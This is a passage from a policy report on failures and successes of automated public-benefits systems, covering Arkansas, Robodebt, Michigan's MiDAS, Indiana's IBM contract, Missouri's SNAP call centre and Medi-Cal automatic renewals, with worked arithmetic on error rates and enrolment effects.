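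Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the litigation revealed that the software vendor's version of the formula left out diabetes problems and miscoded cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Patients and nurses could not have found either error from the result alone, because they had no correct calculation to compare it with.

A state judge struck the formula down in 2018 because officials had not given the public proper notice of the change. The judge did not decide how many hours of care anyone needed. Fixing the code would not have answered that question either, since a formula can run as designed and still assign Dobbs too few hours. Under the old method, two nurses could give similar patients different hours, but a patient could ask the nurse for reasons.

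### Reporting work through a website

Arkansas also provides the closest precedent for the Medicaid work rules in H.R. 1. From June 2018 it required adults aged 30 to 49 in its expansion programme to show 80 hours a month of work or other activities. The state used its data to exempt about two thirds of them automatically. Most of the others had to report every month through a website that closed each night from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and for the first six months they could not report by phone. The state ended a person's coverage for the rest of the calendar year after three months without a satisfactory report.

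More than 18,000 people lost coverage by the end of 2018. Adrian McGonigal, who worked at a poultry plant, reported his hours once and did not realise he had to report them every month. He learned his coverage had ended when he went to collect medicine for his lung disease. He became ill, missed work and lost the job that had met the work requirement.

Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three comparison states for a 2019 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They estimated that more than 95 percent of the Arkansans targeted by the state's Medicaid work requirement already met it or should have been exempt. A third of the target group had heard nothing about it. The uninsured share of Arkansans in the targeted age group, 30 to 49, rose from 10.5 percent in 2016 to 14.5 percent in 2018, and employment did not increase significantly. Respondents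 reported their own work and health, which could overstate compliance, but even a large overstatement would leave most people within the rules.

Officials had designed the system to treat a missing report as a failure to work, so people could lose coverage even when the website worked properly. The state added phone reporting in December 2018. A federal judge stopped the programme in March 2019, and a later survey by the same researchers found that most of the coverage losses had reversed by the end of that year. California plans to begin with data checks that require no monthly report.

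### Accusing people of fraud from averaged wages

Michigan and Australia used software to look for past overpayments. Both systems compared what claimants had reported for a week or fortnight with wage records covering a much longer period, by spreading the wages evenly across that period.

Suppose an Australian student earns nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefits, then takes a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The student reports both correctly. The tax record shows $26,000 for the year, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight, so the software infers $1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, the false debt is:

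13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $5,525

The student owes nothing. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, which people who move on and off benefits rarely have.

The Australian scheme, later known as Robodebt, began in 2015. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, often by contacting employers. At its peak, the automated version sent about 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government abandoned the method in late 2019 and conceded in court that it was unlawful. By then it had raised about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts against some 433,000 people. It repaid what it had collected and cancelled the rest. In 2023, a royal commission under Catherine Holmes reported that officials had received legal warnings before the scheme began. In 2025, the government agreed to pay a further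 A$475 million in compensation.

Michigan's unemployment agency launched its system, MiDAS, in October 2013. When MiDAS found a mismatch, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked after finding work. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud, with a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment. The state then seized wages and tax refunds.

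The agency reviewed its fraud findings after a federal lawsuit. The computer had made 40,195 of them alone up to August 2015, and 85 percent of those, about 34,000, were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, and 44 percent of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference in error rates does not show exactly how much staff reduced errors. The 44 percent error rate also shows that a nominal human check can give little protection against false accusations, partly because of automation bias. Michigan refunded about $21 million and later settled a class action for another $20 million.

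### Failures in 2025 and 2026

In the largest recent ruling, on 6 January 2026, a federal judge held that Florida's notices to people who lost Medicaid coverage because of their income violated due process. The judge wrote that the notices "border on the incomprehensible", as quoted in *Case Explainer*, a summary by the enrollees' lawyers (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026). Florida has used the same mainframe for 35 years to determine Medicaid eligibility and generate termination notices, according to the state's *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (State of Florida, 2026).

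The judge ordered Florida to send proper notices to roughly 500,000 people (WLRN, *Court rules Florida Medicaid termination letters fly in face of federal law*, 2026). The order applied to people whose coverage had ended since March 2023 and whom the state had not reinstated, and it let them keep Medicaid while they appealed (Florida Health Justice Project, *Chianne D. Fact Sheet*, 2026). An appeals court refused to suspend the order, so Florida had to send corrected notices by 1 May or restore coverage (National Health Law Program, *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case*). The same court upheld the ruling on 4 November (National Health Law Program, *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*).

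Nobody has established how many of the 500,000 still qualified for Medicaid. Bad notices are harmful because they hide other errors. A mother who does not know which income figure the state used cannot tell that it is wrong. Tennessee's notices also hid errors. TEDS assembled them from templates and always included a sentence saying that TennCare had looked at different kinds of coverage. Hill's sister believed it, so she assumed that the agency had already considered the category he belonged in.

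No comparable software failure has become public for the CalFresh work rules. CDSS mentioned none in its October announcement, but that was a press release about workforce programmes, where it would be unlikely to disclose one. Terminations could not begin until September, so errors may not have had time to emerge.

The rules could still lead to the faults seen elsewhere. A county must check whether the time limit applies to a person before it starts counting months, according to the Western Center on Law & Poverty's *Time Limits on CalFresh* (2026). If CalSAWS, the counties' case system, started the count early for one group, everyone in it could lose food assistance too soon. CalSAWS automatically stops applying the work rules in the month of a person's 65th birthday, according to CalFresh Guide's *Able-Bodied Adults Without Dependents (ABAWDs)*, but other exemptions have yet to be programmed.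 A California Legislature analysis of Assembly Bill 2765 describes blanket exemptions for groups such as people who receive state developmental disability services, which would begin once CalSAWS had been updated to handle them. Until the system can apply such an exemption itself, a person's food assistance may depend on a worker remembering to enter the exemption.

These failures did not require AI. The renewal systems, TEDS, the Arkansas formula and the Florida mainframe applied fixed instructions, and Robodebt's central step was division. MiDAS was more elaborate, but its wage averaging and its handling of people who did not reply were also programmed rules.

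Predictive software has also caused harm. At the end of 2020, California's unemployment agency stopped payments on 1.1 million claims after a fraud-detection tool from Thomson Reuters flagged them as suspicious. The Legislative Analyst's Office later reported that about 600,000 were legitimate. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model that included nationality among its inputs to choose which childcare-benefit claims to investigate.

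There may be few AI cases partly because agencies adopted AI recently and track it poorly. According to *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026), state officials reported six high-risk "AI-like" systems in 2026, a year after reporting none. The older cases are still relevant to newer tools because a language model that feeds a rules engine can also receive incomplete data or treat a lack of response as a refusal.

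### Comparing software errors with staff errors

SNAP provides the best regular measure of mistakes in benefits work. Each state re-examines a random sample of cases, and federal reviewers check part of the sample. The payment error rate is then:

(overpayments + underpayments) ÷ total benefits paid

Overpayments and underpayments add together in the error rate instead of cancelling. If a state pays 100 households $200 each, overpays ten of them by $150 and underpays five by $120, its error rate is ($1,500 + $600) ÷ $20,000, or 10.5 percent, although 15 percent of households received the wrong amount.

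The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs SNAP nationally, put the national rate at 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion, in the 2025 federal fiscal year (USDA 2026). The rate was 10.93 percent the year before, and USDA (2025) said that figure did not measure fraud. Grocery Dive reported that all but ten states exceeded the 6 percent threshold in 2025. California's rate that year was 10.93 percent, slightly worse than the national rate.

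These rates include staff errors, applicants' mistakes and software faults. Feeding America (2026), a network of food banks, attributes errors to outdated technology as well as staff shortages. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, notes that the 2025 figures mostly describe work done before H.R. 1, so they are limited evidence of how staff or software will handle the new rules.

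In 2024, overpayments made up 9.26 percentage points of SNAP's 10.93% payment error rate and underpayments made up 1.67. Most measured SNAP errors therefore gave households too much, whereas the software failures in TEDS and MiDAS took coverage or money away. Part of that contrast comes from which errors become public. A household that receives $50 too much has no reason to sue, so a rules engine that overpays may never become widely known. The payment error rate, meanwhile, leaves out eligible people whom a county wrongly turned away. A separate federal measure covers denials and terminations, but it also counts faulty notices and missed deadlines.

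That gap could affect how states respond to H.R. 1, under which states with rates of 6 percent or higher will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of benefits, depending on their rate. At its current rate, California would pay 15 percent, or roughly $1.9 billion a year on benefits of about $12.8 billion. A county can lower its rate by calculating income more accurately or by demanding more proof from everyone. If eligible people give up because of those demands, the rate will not count them.

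In a hypothetical agency that handles a million renewals a year, a coding error that wrongly ends coverage in 1 percent of them harms 10,000 people. If 5 percent of those people appeal, the agency receives 500 appeals, and the other 9,500 people stay without coverage unless someone finds the coding error. If 1,000 workers handled the same renewals by hand and each wrongly ended one case in 100, they would also harm 10,000 people.

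| | One coding error | Scattered staff errors |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| When | Possibly all in one overnight run | About 190 a week |
| Who | Everyone with the same feature, such as past SSI | A mixture of people |
| Chance that a second application fails in the same way | Close to 100 percent until someone fixes the code | About 1 percent with a different worker |
| Finding the other victims | One search, if the records show the feature | A review of each file |

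Caudill's two rejected applications illustrate the fourth row, and the 2023 renewals illustrate the last. The Davis family is the exception to the last row because the faulty conversion had destroyed the information TennCare needed for a search. The staff column is based on the assumption that workers err independently, which is only partly true. A misleading manual or a badly designed screen can cause hundreds of workers to make the same mistake, as when Tennessee's workers did not consistently look for markers outside the usual place.

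Appeals may not reveal a coding error quickly. TennCare's 88,604 appeals averaged about 2,000 a month, although the pandemic pause made the monthly numbers uneven. An extra 500 appeals in one month would stand out, but 500 spread over a year would add about 40 a month and could pass for normal variation. Staff would notice the error sooner if they recorded the reason for each reversal and looked for clusters.

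Software can still be the better choice on average. Suppose staff wrongly end 1 percent of cases every year, while nine out of ten software releases cause no wrongful terminations and the tenth wrongly ends 5 percent of cases. With one release and a million renewals a year, staff errors would harm 10,000 people annually. Software errors would harm an average of 5,000 people a year, but they would harm 50,000 in the bad year, all looking for help at about the same time. An agency can reduce that number by trying each release on a small batch first. If it runs 10,000 renewals and checks every termination before sending notices, reviewers can catch the roughly 500 wrongful terminations from a defective release before anyone loses coverage.

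## What happened when call centres and software replaced caseworkers

Indiana introduced its new welfare system in 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, and tens of thousands of calls to the new call centres soon went unanswered. The state still extended the system to 47 more counties by the following May before stopping. Because the other 33 counties never changed over, Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, could estimate how many people the new system had kept off benefits.

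### Indiana's contract with IBM

Under Indiana's old system, each family had a local caseworker who met them in person and guided them through the whole application. Governor Mitch Daniels thought this was wasteful, prone to error and open to fraud. Officials were especially worried about personal ties between caseworkers and clients, after one caseworker conspired with church members to take $62,000 in benefits. The state's SNAP error rates were slightly above the national average but lower than in neighbouring Ohio and Michigan.

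In December 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress Should Not Block Welfare Modernization in Indiana*, a conservative think tank's defence of the plan, predicted savings of $500 million over that period. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to the private call centres. The contractor's staff answered calls, collected documents and prepared the cases. The remaining state employees still made the final decision on each case, which federal law reserves for merit staff in SNAP.

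Clients could now apply online or by phone without meeting anyone. Software split their cases into tasks in a statewide queue, and workers took tasks from the queue instead of following particular families. Someone who called three times spoke to three different workers, and many workers were poorly trained on the new system.

Central scanning of documents caused many of the wrongful denials. If a client sent in a pay stub on time but nobody had attached it to her case by the deadline, the worker who opened the case saw a missing document. The new procedures often treated this as a refusal to cooperate, and one missing document was enough for a denial. The notice did not say what was missing, and a client who called to ask might not get through. Wu and Meyer, drawing on Virginia Eubanks's 2018 book about the case, report that the backlog grew from about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December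 2007 to nearly 283,000 lost ones by early 2009. Clients also had to resubmit papers that county offices already held, because the new system accepted only scanned records. Some call-centre workers were so far behind that they recommended denials early to make their cases look on time.

The state later described some of the results in its lawsuit against IBM. One woman missed a phone interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She called to explain and lost her benefits anyway. A deaf applicant faced a long delay because the system required a phone interview.

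Indiana halted the expansion in January 2009, demanded a plan of corrections in March, and ended the contract that December. According to *Caseworkers vs Computers* (Eubanks, 2013), legislators were by then considering a bill to put a state caseworker in every local welfare office. The state replaced IBM's system with a "hybrid" that kept online applications but returned eligibility work to local offices, where clients could again meet a caseworker.

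Indiana and IBM sued each other for breach of contract. In 2012 a trial judge ruled for IBM, rejecting the state's claim for $125 million and bringing the total that Indiana owed IBM to $52 million. He still blamed both parties and called the affair "a perfect storm of misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition" (Law360, 2012). An appeals court disagreed with the ruling, holding that the contract was essentially about serving poor people lawfully and that IBM had failed to do so after 36 months and $437 million, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court*. The state's highest court agreed in 2016 that the breach was material. The trial court then awarded Indiana $128 million and credited IBM with about $49.5 million in fees, so IBM owed roughly $78 million before interest. The Indiana Supreme Court (2019) upheld this result.

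These rulings settled who had broken the contract, but not how many people had lost benefits as a result. *Supreme Court Rules For State Over IBM*, from Inside INdiana Business, reports that IBM blamed its difficulties on the recession and the floods of 2008, which is a plausible alternative explanation.

### How many people lost benefits

A simple comparison of enrolment before and after the change would be misleading, because the recession was pushing more people onto benefits everywhere. Wu and Meyer therefore compared the change in the 59 automated counties with the change in the others over the same months:

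effect = change in automated counties − change in other counties

If enrolment rose by 5 percent in the automated counties and by 20 percent elsewhere, the estimated effect of automation would be a loss of about 15 percentage points, even though no county's enrolment fell. The method assumes that enrolment in the two groups would have followed the same path without automation. Their SNAP enrolment had moved almost in parallel for the previous 18 years. Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties, which contain Indianapolis and part of greater Chicago and are unlike any of the automated counties.

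The study used records of nearly three million recipients of SNAP, Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to poor families with children. The table gives enrolment in the automated counties relative to the others.

| Programme | After one year | Average over three years | After six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | −15% | −10.1% | −3%, not statistically significant |
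| TANF | −24% | −19.0% | No difference |
| Medicaid | −4% | −2.8% | −2% |

The six-year column shows enrolment four years after Indiana dropped the system. By then, most of the SNAP loss had disappeared. The TANF gap had closed completely, probably because the programme has time limits and few of the families on it in 2007 would still have been enrolled anyway. Medicaid recovered least, although its losses had been the smallest. The hybrid system kept parts of the old one, which could explain some of the remaining losses.

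IBM's explanation does not account for these losses. Leaving out the 26 counties with severe flood damage barely changed the estimates, and unemployment moved similarly in both groups. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, showed almost no difference. Wu and Meyer also compared all of Indiana with a weighted mixture of other states and found a SNAP gap of about 10 percent at its widest. Since the automated counties held 48 percent of the caseload, a 15 percent loss there would lower the state total by only about 7 percent. The county comparison therefore doesn't seem to exaggerate the damage.

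The Medicaid result is less certain. Counties changed over in regional groups, so neighbouring counties may have shared other influences. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the SNAP and TANF losses over three years remained statistically significant at the 10 percent level, but the Medicaid loss did not.

### Which people lost them

The three programmes differed mainly in how often people had to prove their eligibility again. TANF families renewed every six months and reported every change of income in between, SNAP households renewed every six to twelve months, and Medicaid members usually renewed once a year. To test whether TANF enrolment fell more because TANF families were poorer and less able to cope with a bad system, Wu and Meyer looked at people who were receiving all three benefits just before the change. Over three years, enrolment in this group fell by 11.5 percent in TANF and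 4.2 percent in SNAP, and hardly at all in Medicaid. The same people kept one benefit and lost another, so the programmes' requirements explain most of the difference in enrolment losses.

H.R. 1 will move expansion adults in California from yearly to six-monthly Medi-Cal renewals, so Indiana's small Medicaid losses under yearly renewals may understate how many of them would lose coverage in a similar breakdown. But automatic renewals now spare many Medi-Cal members the paperwork that Indiana required.

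The system affected applicants and existing recipients differently. In the automated counties, people who newly joined SNAP had incomes 8.9 percent lower than would otherwise be expected and were 6.7 percent more likely to be disabled, which means that the better-off applicants had dropped out. People who left SNAP also had incomes 7.9 percent lower than expected and were 5.1 percent more likely to be disabled, so at renewal the system was removing people who needed the help more.

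The first result is much easier to defend than the losses at renewal. Someone with other income may decide that a few dollars of food assistance are not worth hours on the phone, and some of those who gave up were probably ineligible. The share of Indiana's SNAP cases with overpayments also fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, although those figures cover the whole state and can't show whether the automated counties caused the fall. People who come up for renewal, however, have already shown that they qualify, and the ones who dropped out had been on SNAP for longer than usual.

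Over the first three years, SNAP enrolment fell by an additional 8.3 percentage points in counties with above-median poverty. The first 12 counties also did worse than those that followed, perhaps because they had less warning or spent longer under the system.

### Texas loses its staff too early

Texas had tried something similar just before Indiana. In 2005 it signed an $899 million contract with a group of companies led by Accenture to run call centres and process applications for several benefit programmes. The trial began in two counties around Austin in January 2006. Thousands of children wrongly lost public health insurance, and Texas cancelled the contract in 2007.

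Texas had planned to close local offices and eliminate thousands of jobs once the call centres were working. Many experienced eligibility workers left before then because they had heard their jobs would be cut, so the offices were short of staff when the cases came back to them. Indiana signed its contract when the Texas trial was already failing.

In 2004, Florida replaced caseworkers with online questionnaires and expected thousands of community organisations, with little money or training, to give clients a computer and help them use it. Much of the caseworkers' job moved to these organisations.

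### Missouri's unanswered interview line

A state can produce similar failures with its own employees, as Missouri did. In July 2013 it ended most face-to-face contact with caseworkers and moved to central processing with new software. Applicants dropped off their papers and waited for a phone call. Food assistance rolls had fallen by 3.3 percent by December, according to KBIA's *Mo. food stamp rolls drop with less in-person help* (2013), but there is no comparison group to show how much of the decline the change caused.

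In 2014 Missouri reprimanded the private company that ran its call centre because callers were waiting more than six minutes. The state later stopped using a private vendor, according to The Community Voice's *Missouri judge denies state's request to dismiss federal SNAP lawsuit* (2022). KCUR's *Missouri's 'unacceptably long' call center wait times for food assistance* (2022) reported that the average wait had reached an hour and a half by August 2022.

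Mary Holmes, who has throat cancer and chronic lung disease, applied for food assistance in January 2022. She paid a relative to drive her to a state office and asked to be interviewed there, but staff told her to wait for a call. When she rang the interview line, a recording said that 472 people were ahead of her. She held for two hours. The next day there were 692, and she gave up after an hour and 37 minutes. In February the state denied her application because she had not completed an interview. She was interviewed and approved only after she sued.

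In its May 2024 decision in *Holmes v. Knodell*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri described how this happened. The state had 200 to 300 call-centre workers, who handled general questions, texts and online chats as well as interviews. By its own estimate, answering 80 percent of interview calls within two minutes would take about 400 people doing nothing else.

Even a small shortage of staff can produce long waits, because unanswered calls accumulate. Suppose 330 people an hour call for an interview and staff can handle 300. After eight hours, 240 callers are waiting and the last of them will wait 48 minutes, even though the centre can handle 91 percent of the calls. Missouri's shortage was much larger. In July 2023 the average wait was over 50 minutes, and about a third of callers who reached the interview queue hung up before anyone answered.

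The phone software turned away another 64,053 calls that month. Once the queue passed a set length, the program estimated the new caller's wait, added two hours as a margin, and disconnected the call if the resulting time was after closing. Someone who rang at 2.30 p.m. with an expected wait of 100 minutes would probably have reached a worker at 4.10, but the program would calculate 6.10, ten minutes after closing, and end the call.

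Other features meant to help applicants were too limited to make up for the missing staff. An automatic dialler called most applicants once, on the day after the state registered their application. Anyone who answered but did not have 20 to 30 minutes free never got another automatic call. People could book a phone appointment, but the whole state had only 15 slots an hour, or at most 180 in a 12-hour day. The dialler alone usually made 1,300 to 2,500 calls a day. Callers heard about appointments only after reaching the queue, so those the software disconnected before then never heard about them. Of the state's 123 local offices, 19 had one employee and 60 had two.

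The eligibility system automatically denied an application if the record showed no interview after 30 days, no matter how often the applicant had called. More than half of all denials in July 2023 were for this reason.

Judge Douglas Harpool found that Missouri had violated federal SNAP law, disability law and the constitutional guarantee of due process. A year later he wrote that the state had made "no progress", KCUR (2025) reported. He ordered the state to answer 90 percent of callers within 20 minutes and to keep rejections for missed interviews below 20 percent of applications. The average wait in March 2025 had been almost 50 minutes, according to *Federal Court Orders Missouri to Take Remedial Action to Improve SNAP Program*, a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers at the National Center for Law and Economic Justice.

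KFF Health News' *New Work Requirement Adds Red Tape to Missouri's Snarled Food Aid System* found that in the 16 months after the first ruling, nearly half of denials were still due at least partly to a missing interview. By May 2025, the state had not documented hiring any additional workers, though it said temporary workers elsewhere had freed staff for SNAP. The National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal changes delay long-overdue overhaul of Missouri's troubled safety net systems* reported that the state's later monthly reports suggested some improvement, with fewer disconnected calls and fewer denials based only on the interview.

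On appeal, the state's lawyer said the situation was fluid after the pandemic and many workers had not wanted to return to the office, according to Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit*. In *Holmes v. Bax*, issued on 19 August 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld the due process ruling. The judges reasoned that the chance to appeal afterwards was not enough, because people need food in the meantime. But they also held that individuals cannot sue under the parts of SNAP law the plaintiffs relied on, and they cancelled Harpool's order. He had not considered whether another legal remedy would be adequate, and his order covered every applicant in the state, not just the plaintiffs. The case went back to him, and for now the 20-minute target does not bind Missouri.

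### Social Security's staff cuts and telephone agent

The Social Security Administration, which pays federal retirement and disability benefits, reduced its staff and expanded automated phone service in 2025. In February it announced a target of 50,000 employees, down from about 57,000. It also put an AI voice agent on its national phone line, and that summer it reassigned about 1,000 field-office employees to answer calls.

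The agency's reported average wait fell from about half an hour in January 2025 to under ten minutes by September. Its inspector general later found the published figures accurate, but the average counted people who accepted a callback as waiting zero minutes. Suppose four callers hold for 20 minutes each, and six accept callbacks that come after 90 minutes. The reported average would be 8 minutes (80 ÷ 10), but callers would wait an average of 62 minutes (620 ÷ 10) to speak to someone.

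Calls that end with the voice agent are also hard to classify, since a caller may hang up satisfied or frustrated. KFF Health News reported in 2025 that callers had received answers to questions they had not asked, and that former officials said they had tested an earlier version of the agent and shelved it. When Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff made 50 test calls that June, more than half never reached a person. Warren was a critic of the cuts and the sample was small, but the test measured how often callers reached a person, which the official average left out.

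If waits did get shorter, the reason may be the 1,000 extra people answering the phones rather than the voice agent. Transferring them left local offices with fewer staff. Deshpande and Li's study of office closures found that crowding at such offices reduced the number of successful disability claims.

### Which cause did the damage

The cases combine changes that an agency could make separately.

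| Case | Who ran the phones | What software did | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | IBM | Divided cases into tasks in a statewide queue | Two thirds of state staff moved to the contractor |
| Texas | Accenture's group | Processed applications centrally | Experienced workers left early |
| Missouri | The state, after an earlier contractor | Disconnected callers and denied cases at 30 days | 200 to 300 workers with mixed duties; about 400 needed for interviews alone |
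| Social Security | The federal agency | Answered calls with a voice agent | Target cut by 7,000 |

Wu and Meyer's study is the strongest evidence that any of these changes caused people to lose benefits, but it measures only the combined effect of Indiana's changes. Every automated county got the contractor, the central queue and the new software at the same time as it lost its assigned caseworkers. Wu and Meyer blame the lack of personal help, the low tolerance for mistakes and the overwhelmed call centres. The court records support all three explanations, but the enrolment figures cannot show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would have required some counties with online applications and their old caseworkers, and others with a central queue run by the state.

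Call centres could also fail under state control. Missouri's phone waits grew far longer after the state took over from a contractor, although this doesn't prove that the contractor was better, because the pandemic and a greater reliance on phone interviews had changed the work. In Indiana, SNAP enrolment in the automated counties began to recover around the time the state revised IBM's contract, and the recovery slowed after the contract ended. Removing the company therefore can't explain why enrolment began to recover.

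The effect of centralisation is the hardest to isolate because none of these examples had a central queue with enough trained staff. A statewide queue can use staff more efficiently, since workers in quiet counties can take calls from busy ones, but it also separates clients from anyone who knows their case.

Access to an interview is the only factor that researchers have isolated. They did so in the San Francisco study by Homonoff and Somerville and the Los Angeles experiment by Giannella and colleagues. Under a federal waiver, Missouri used nearly the same on-demand method as Los Angeles, but its callers waited 50 minutes instead of two and a half minutes and had no guaranteed appointment to fall back on.

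Nobody has measured the separate effect of Missouri's software, but its role is clear from the design. A staff shortage delayed interviews, and the 30-day rule turned those delays into denials. The phone system already had records of applicants' calls, and the court used some of those records as evidence. The state could have programmed the eligibility system to hold an application open when the records showed the applicant had tried to get through. Nobody would have received food assistance sooner, but Holmes would have kept her place and her original application date.

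## Where automation has helped people get and keep benefits

Missouri denied people even though it had records of them trying to complete their applications. With automatic renewal, Medicaid agencies instead use records they already hold to renew members' coverage without a form. This is the strongest case for automation in benefits work because it has kept millions of people covered. California has counts from before, during and after the period when it relied on automatic renewal most.

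### How software renews Medi-Cal

Federal rules require states to try automatic renewal first, according to KFF's *Medicaid/CHIP Monthly Enrollment Tracker*, from a health policy research organisation. In California the process starts about two months before the renewal is due:

1. The system takes the income and household details already in the member's case.
2. It requests current income data from electronic sources, such as wage records.
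3. It compares the two sets of figures with each other and with the income limit.
4. If they are close enough and the member qualifies, it renews the coverage.
5. If not, the county sends a form with the known details filled in. A member who does not return it loses coverage, but has 90 days to send the information and get it back without a gap.

The two income figures often differ a little, so the state has to decide how much difference to accept. *Lessons from the Medi-Cal Unwinding* (Gekas Steeby, Tocher and colleagues, 2025) reports that California accepted a gap of up to 20 percent during the "unwinding", when states resumed renewals after the pandemic pause. For a single adult, the limit is about $1,800 a month. If the case lists $1,700 and the wage record shows $1,900, the gap is about 11 percent, and the software renews the coverage even though the second figure is over the limit.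 If the wage record shows $2,200, the gap is too large and the member gets a form.

Sometimes the databases return nothing, for example because the member has no job or works for cash. Temporary federal permissions, known as flexibilities, let California renew coverage for many of these people anyway. One covered members who had reported no income, and another covered members whose recorded income was at or below the poverty level. A third let the state skip the data check for people with stable income, such as a pension. These renewals depended on a change to the rule for missing data and did not require better software.

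### What happened to renewals

In June 2023, near the start of the unwinding, software renewed 27 percent of the Californians due for renewal, and 19 percent lost coverage for procedural reasons, according to DHCS (2023). Gekas Steeby and colleagues report that the share renewed automatically rose from 31 percent over the first three months of the unwinding to 63 percent over the last three.

The timing suggests that the flexibilities caused much of the improvement. They took effect in December 2023, according to *Medi-Cal Redetermination Update* (2025), a notice from the Los Angeles health plan L.A. Care. The share of members due for renewal who lost coverage fell from 21 percent in November to about 9 percent in December, according to a state official quoted in American Community Media's *One Year After Medi-Cal Renewals, Health Care Expanded for Californians* (2024). Outreach and the job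 market rarely change enough in a month to explain a drop that large.

The flexibilities ended on 30 June 2025. DHCS (2025) reported that software renewed 78 percent of the members due for renewal that month, and 3 percent lost coverage for procedural reasons. By October, the DHCS figures were 46 and 15 percent. These are initial counts, made before counties had finished every case. The best months to compare are February 2025 and February 2026, because DHCS updated both sets of figures, the second in its *Monthly Report* (2026), after counties had about three more months to finish the cases.

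| Outcome | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members due for renewal | 996,832 | 1,003,079 |
| Renewed automatically | 755,759 (76%) | 432,155 (43%) |
| Renewed with a form | 134,719 (14%) | 217,412 (22%) |
| Found ineligible | 23,698 (2%) | 31,384 (3%) |
| Lost coverage for procedural reasons | 55,742 (6%) | 217,510 (22%) |
| Still unfinished | 26,914 (3%) | 104,618 (10%) |

Software renewed 324,000 fewer people in the second February, but counties found only 7,700 more people ineligible. Procedural losses rose by 162,000.

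Only part of that increase came from more people needing a form. Among members whom software could not renew, the share who lost coverage for procedural reasons also rose, from 23 percent in February 2025 to 38 percent in February 2026. At the earlier rate, about 132,000 people would have lost coverage in February 2026, 85,500 fewer than did. Many members had not seen a renewal form for years, and counties had more than twice as many cases to process.

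Some people may also have been afraid to reply. The California Health Care Foundation's *What Data Tell Us About 730,000 Californians Who Have Left Medi-Cal* (2026) reports that enrolment fell by 730,000 between June 2025 and March 2026, and that undocumented immigrants made up a third of the fall. It suggests the job market, the end of the flexibilities and fear of immigration enforcement as possible causes. Fear could explain unreturned forms, but not why software renewed fewer people, since members don't have to do anything to be renewed automatically.

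The flexibilities may also have kept some ineligible people on Medi-Cal, because a rule that renews people when the databases return nothing will also renew someone who earns too much in cash. If all the extra people who lost coverage in February 2026 were ineligible, the flexibilities had been keeping about 170,000 ineligible people enrolled a month, or 22 percent of automatic renewals. If only those whom counties found ineligible were, the share was about 1 percent. Nobody has measured the true share for Medi-Cal, but it is probably closer to the low end, because Homonoff and Somerville found that most CalFresh households that dropped out and came back still had wages under the limit.

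The federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed 140 California cases and found nine errors, none of them among the 35 automatic renewals (*California Generally Completed Medicaid Eligibility Actions During the Unwinding Period*, 2024). This is somewhat reassuring, but with so few automatic renewals in the sample, their true error rate could still be as high as 8 percent. The auditors tested only whether the state had followed its rules, not whether each person's income was really below the limit.

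The share of renewals done automatically also rose in other states, but less sharply. TechTarget cited a KFF finding that, as of October 2023, 55 percent of people who had kept Medicaid had been renewed automatically. KFF's tracker put the share at 61 percent by September 2024. In April 2026 it was a little over two thirds, calculated from CMS's national summary *April 2026* (2026), in which 47 percent of everyone due for renewal was renewed by software and another 22 percent through forms.

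The share of Medicaid terminations made for procedural reasons fell from 74 percent in the first month of the unwinding to 66 percent in the twelfth, according to KFF, but was about 75 percent in April 2026. That month, 15 percent of people due for renewal nationally lost coverage for procedural reasons, compared with 20 percent in California. DHCS reported an automatic renewal rate of 42 percent for California, while rates across states ranged from 5 to 82 percent. All states work under the same federal law, so those with the lowest rates could probably use data to renew many more people automatically.

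### Exempting CalFresh recipients from data

California is using a similar method to protect people from the new CalFresh work rules. About 2.7 million recipients are aged 18 to 64. At an April hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 2 on Human Services* (2026), Alexis Fernández Garcia of CDSS estimated that the state's eligibility system already had the data to exempt about two thirds of them, or 1.8 million, on grounds such as disability, pregnancy or caring for someone. Those exemptions were already automated.

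The system held no such fact about the remaining 955,000 people. Some don't qualify for an exemption and don't work enough hours. Others have an illness that no agency has recorded, or work enough hours but in jobs that leave no record of those hours. H.R. 1 also enlarged the group by ending exemptions for veterans and others. Coryell (2026), in *Veterans on CalFresh in Mendocino County are no longer exempt*, counted 246 recipients under 65 in that county who had served in the military. Some of them will qualify for an exemption on other grounds.

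CDSS then looked for exemptions in other departments' records. DHCS can identify people whose Medi-Cal data show a disabling condition, and the Department of Developmental Services can identify its own clients. CDSS planned to combine these records in a master file and send it to CalSAWS, which would attach an exemption to each matching case. A worker who opened the case at recertification would see the exemption. Garcia expected this to cover about 200,000 people at first, which would leave about 755,000.

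The match depends on treating Medicaid's "medically frail" and SNAP's "unfit for work" as near equivalents. Garcia acknowledged the overlap was imperfect but said people who qualify under one can qualify under the other. She also said old data were less of a problem here because most of the conditions last for years.

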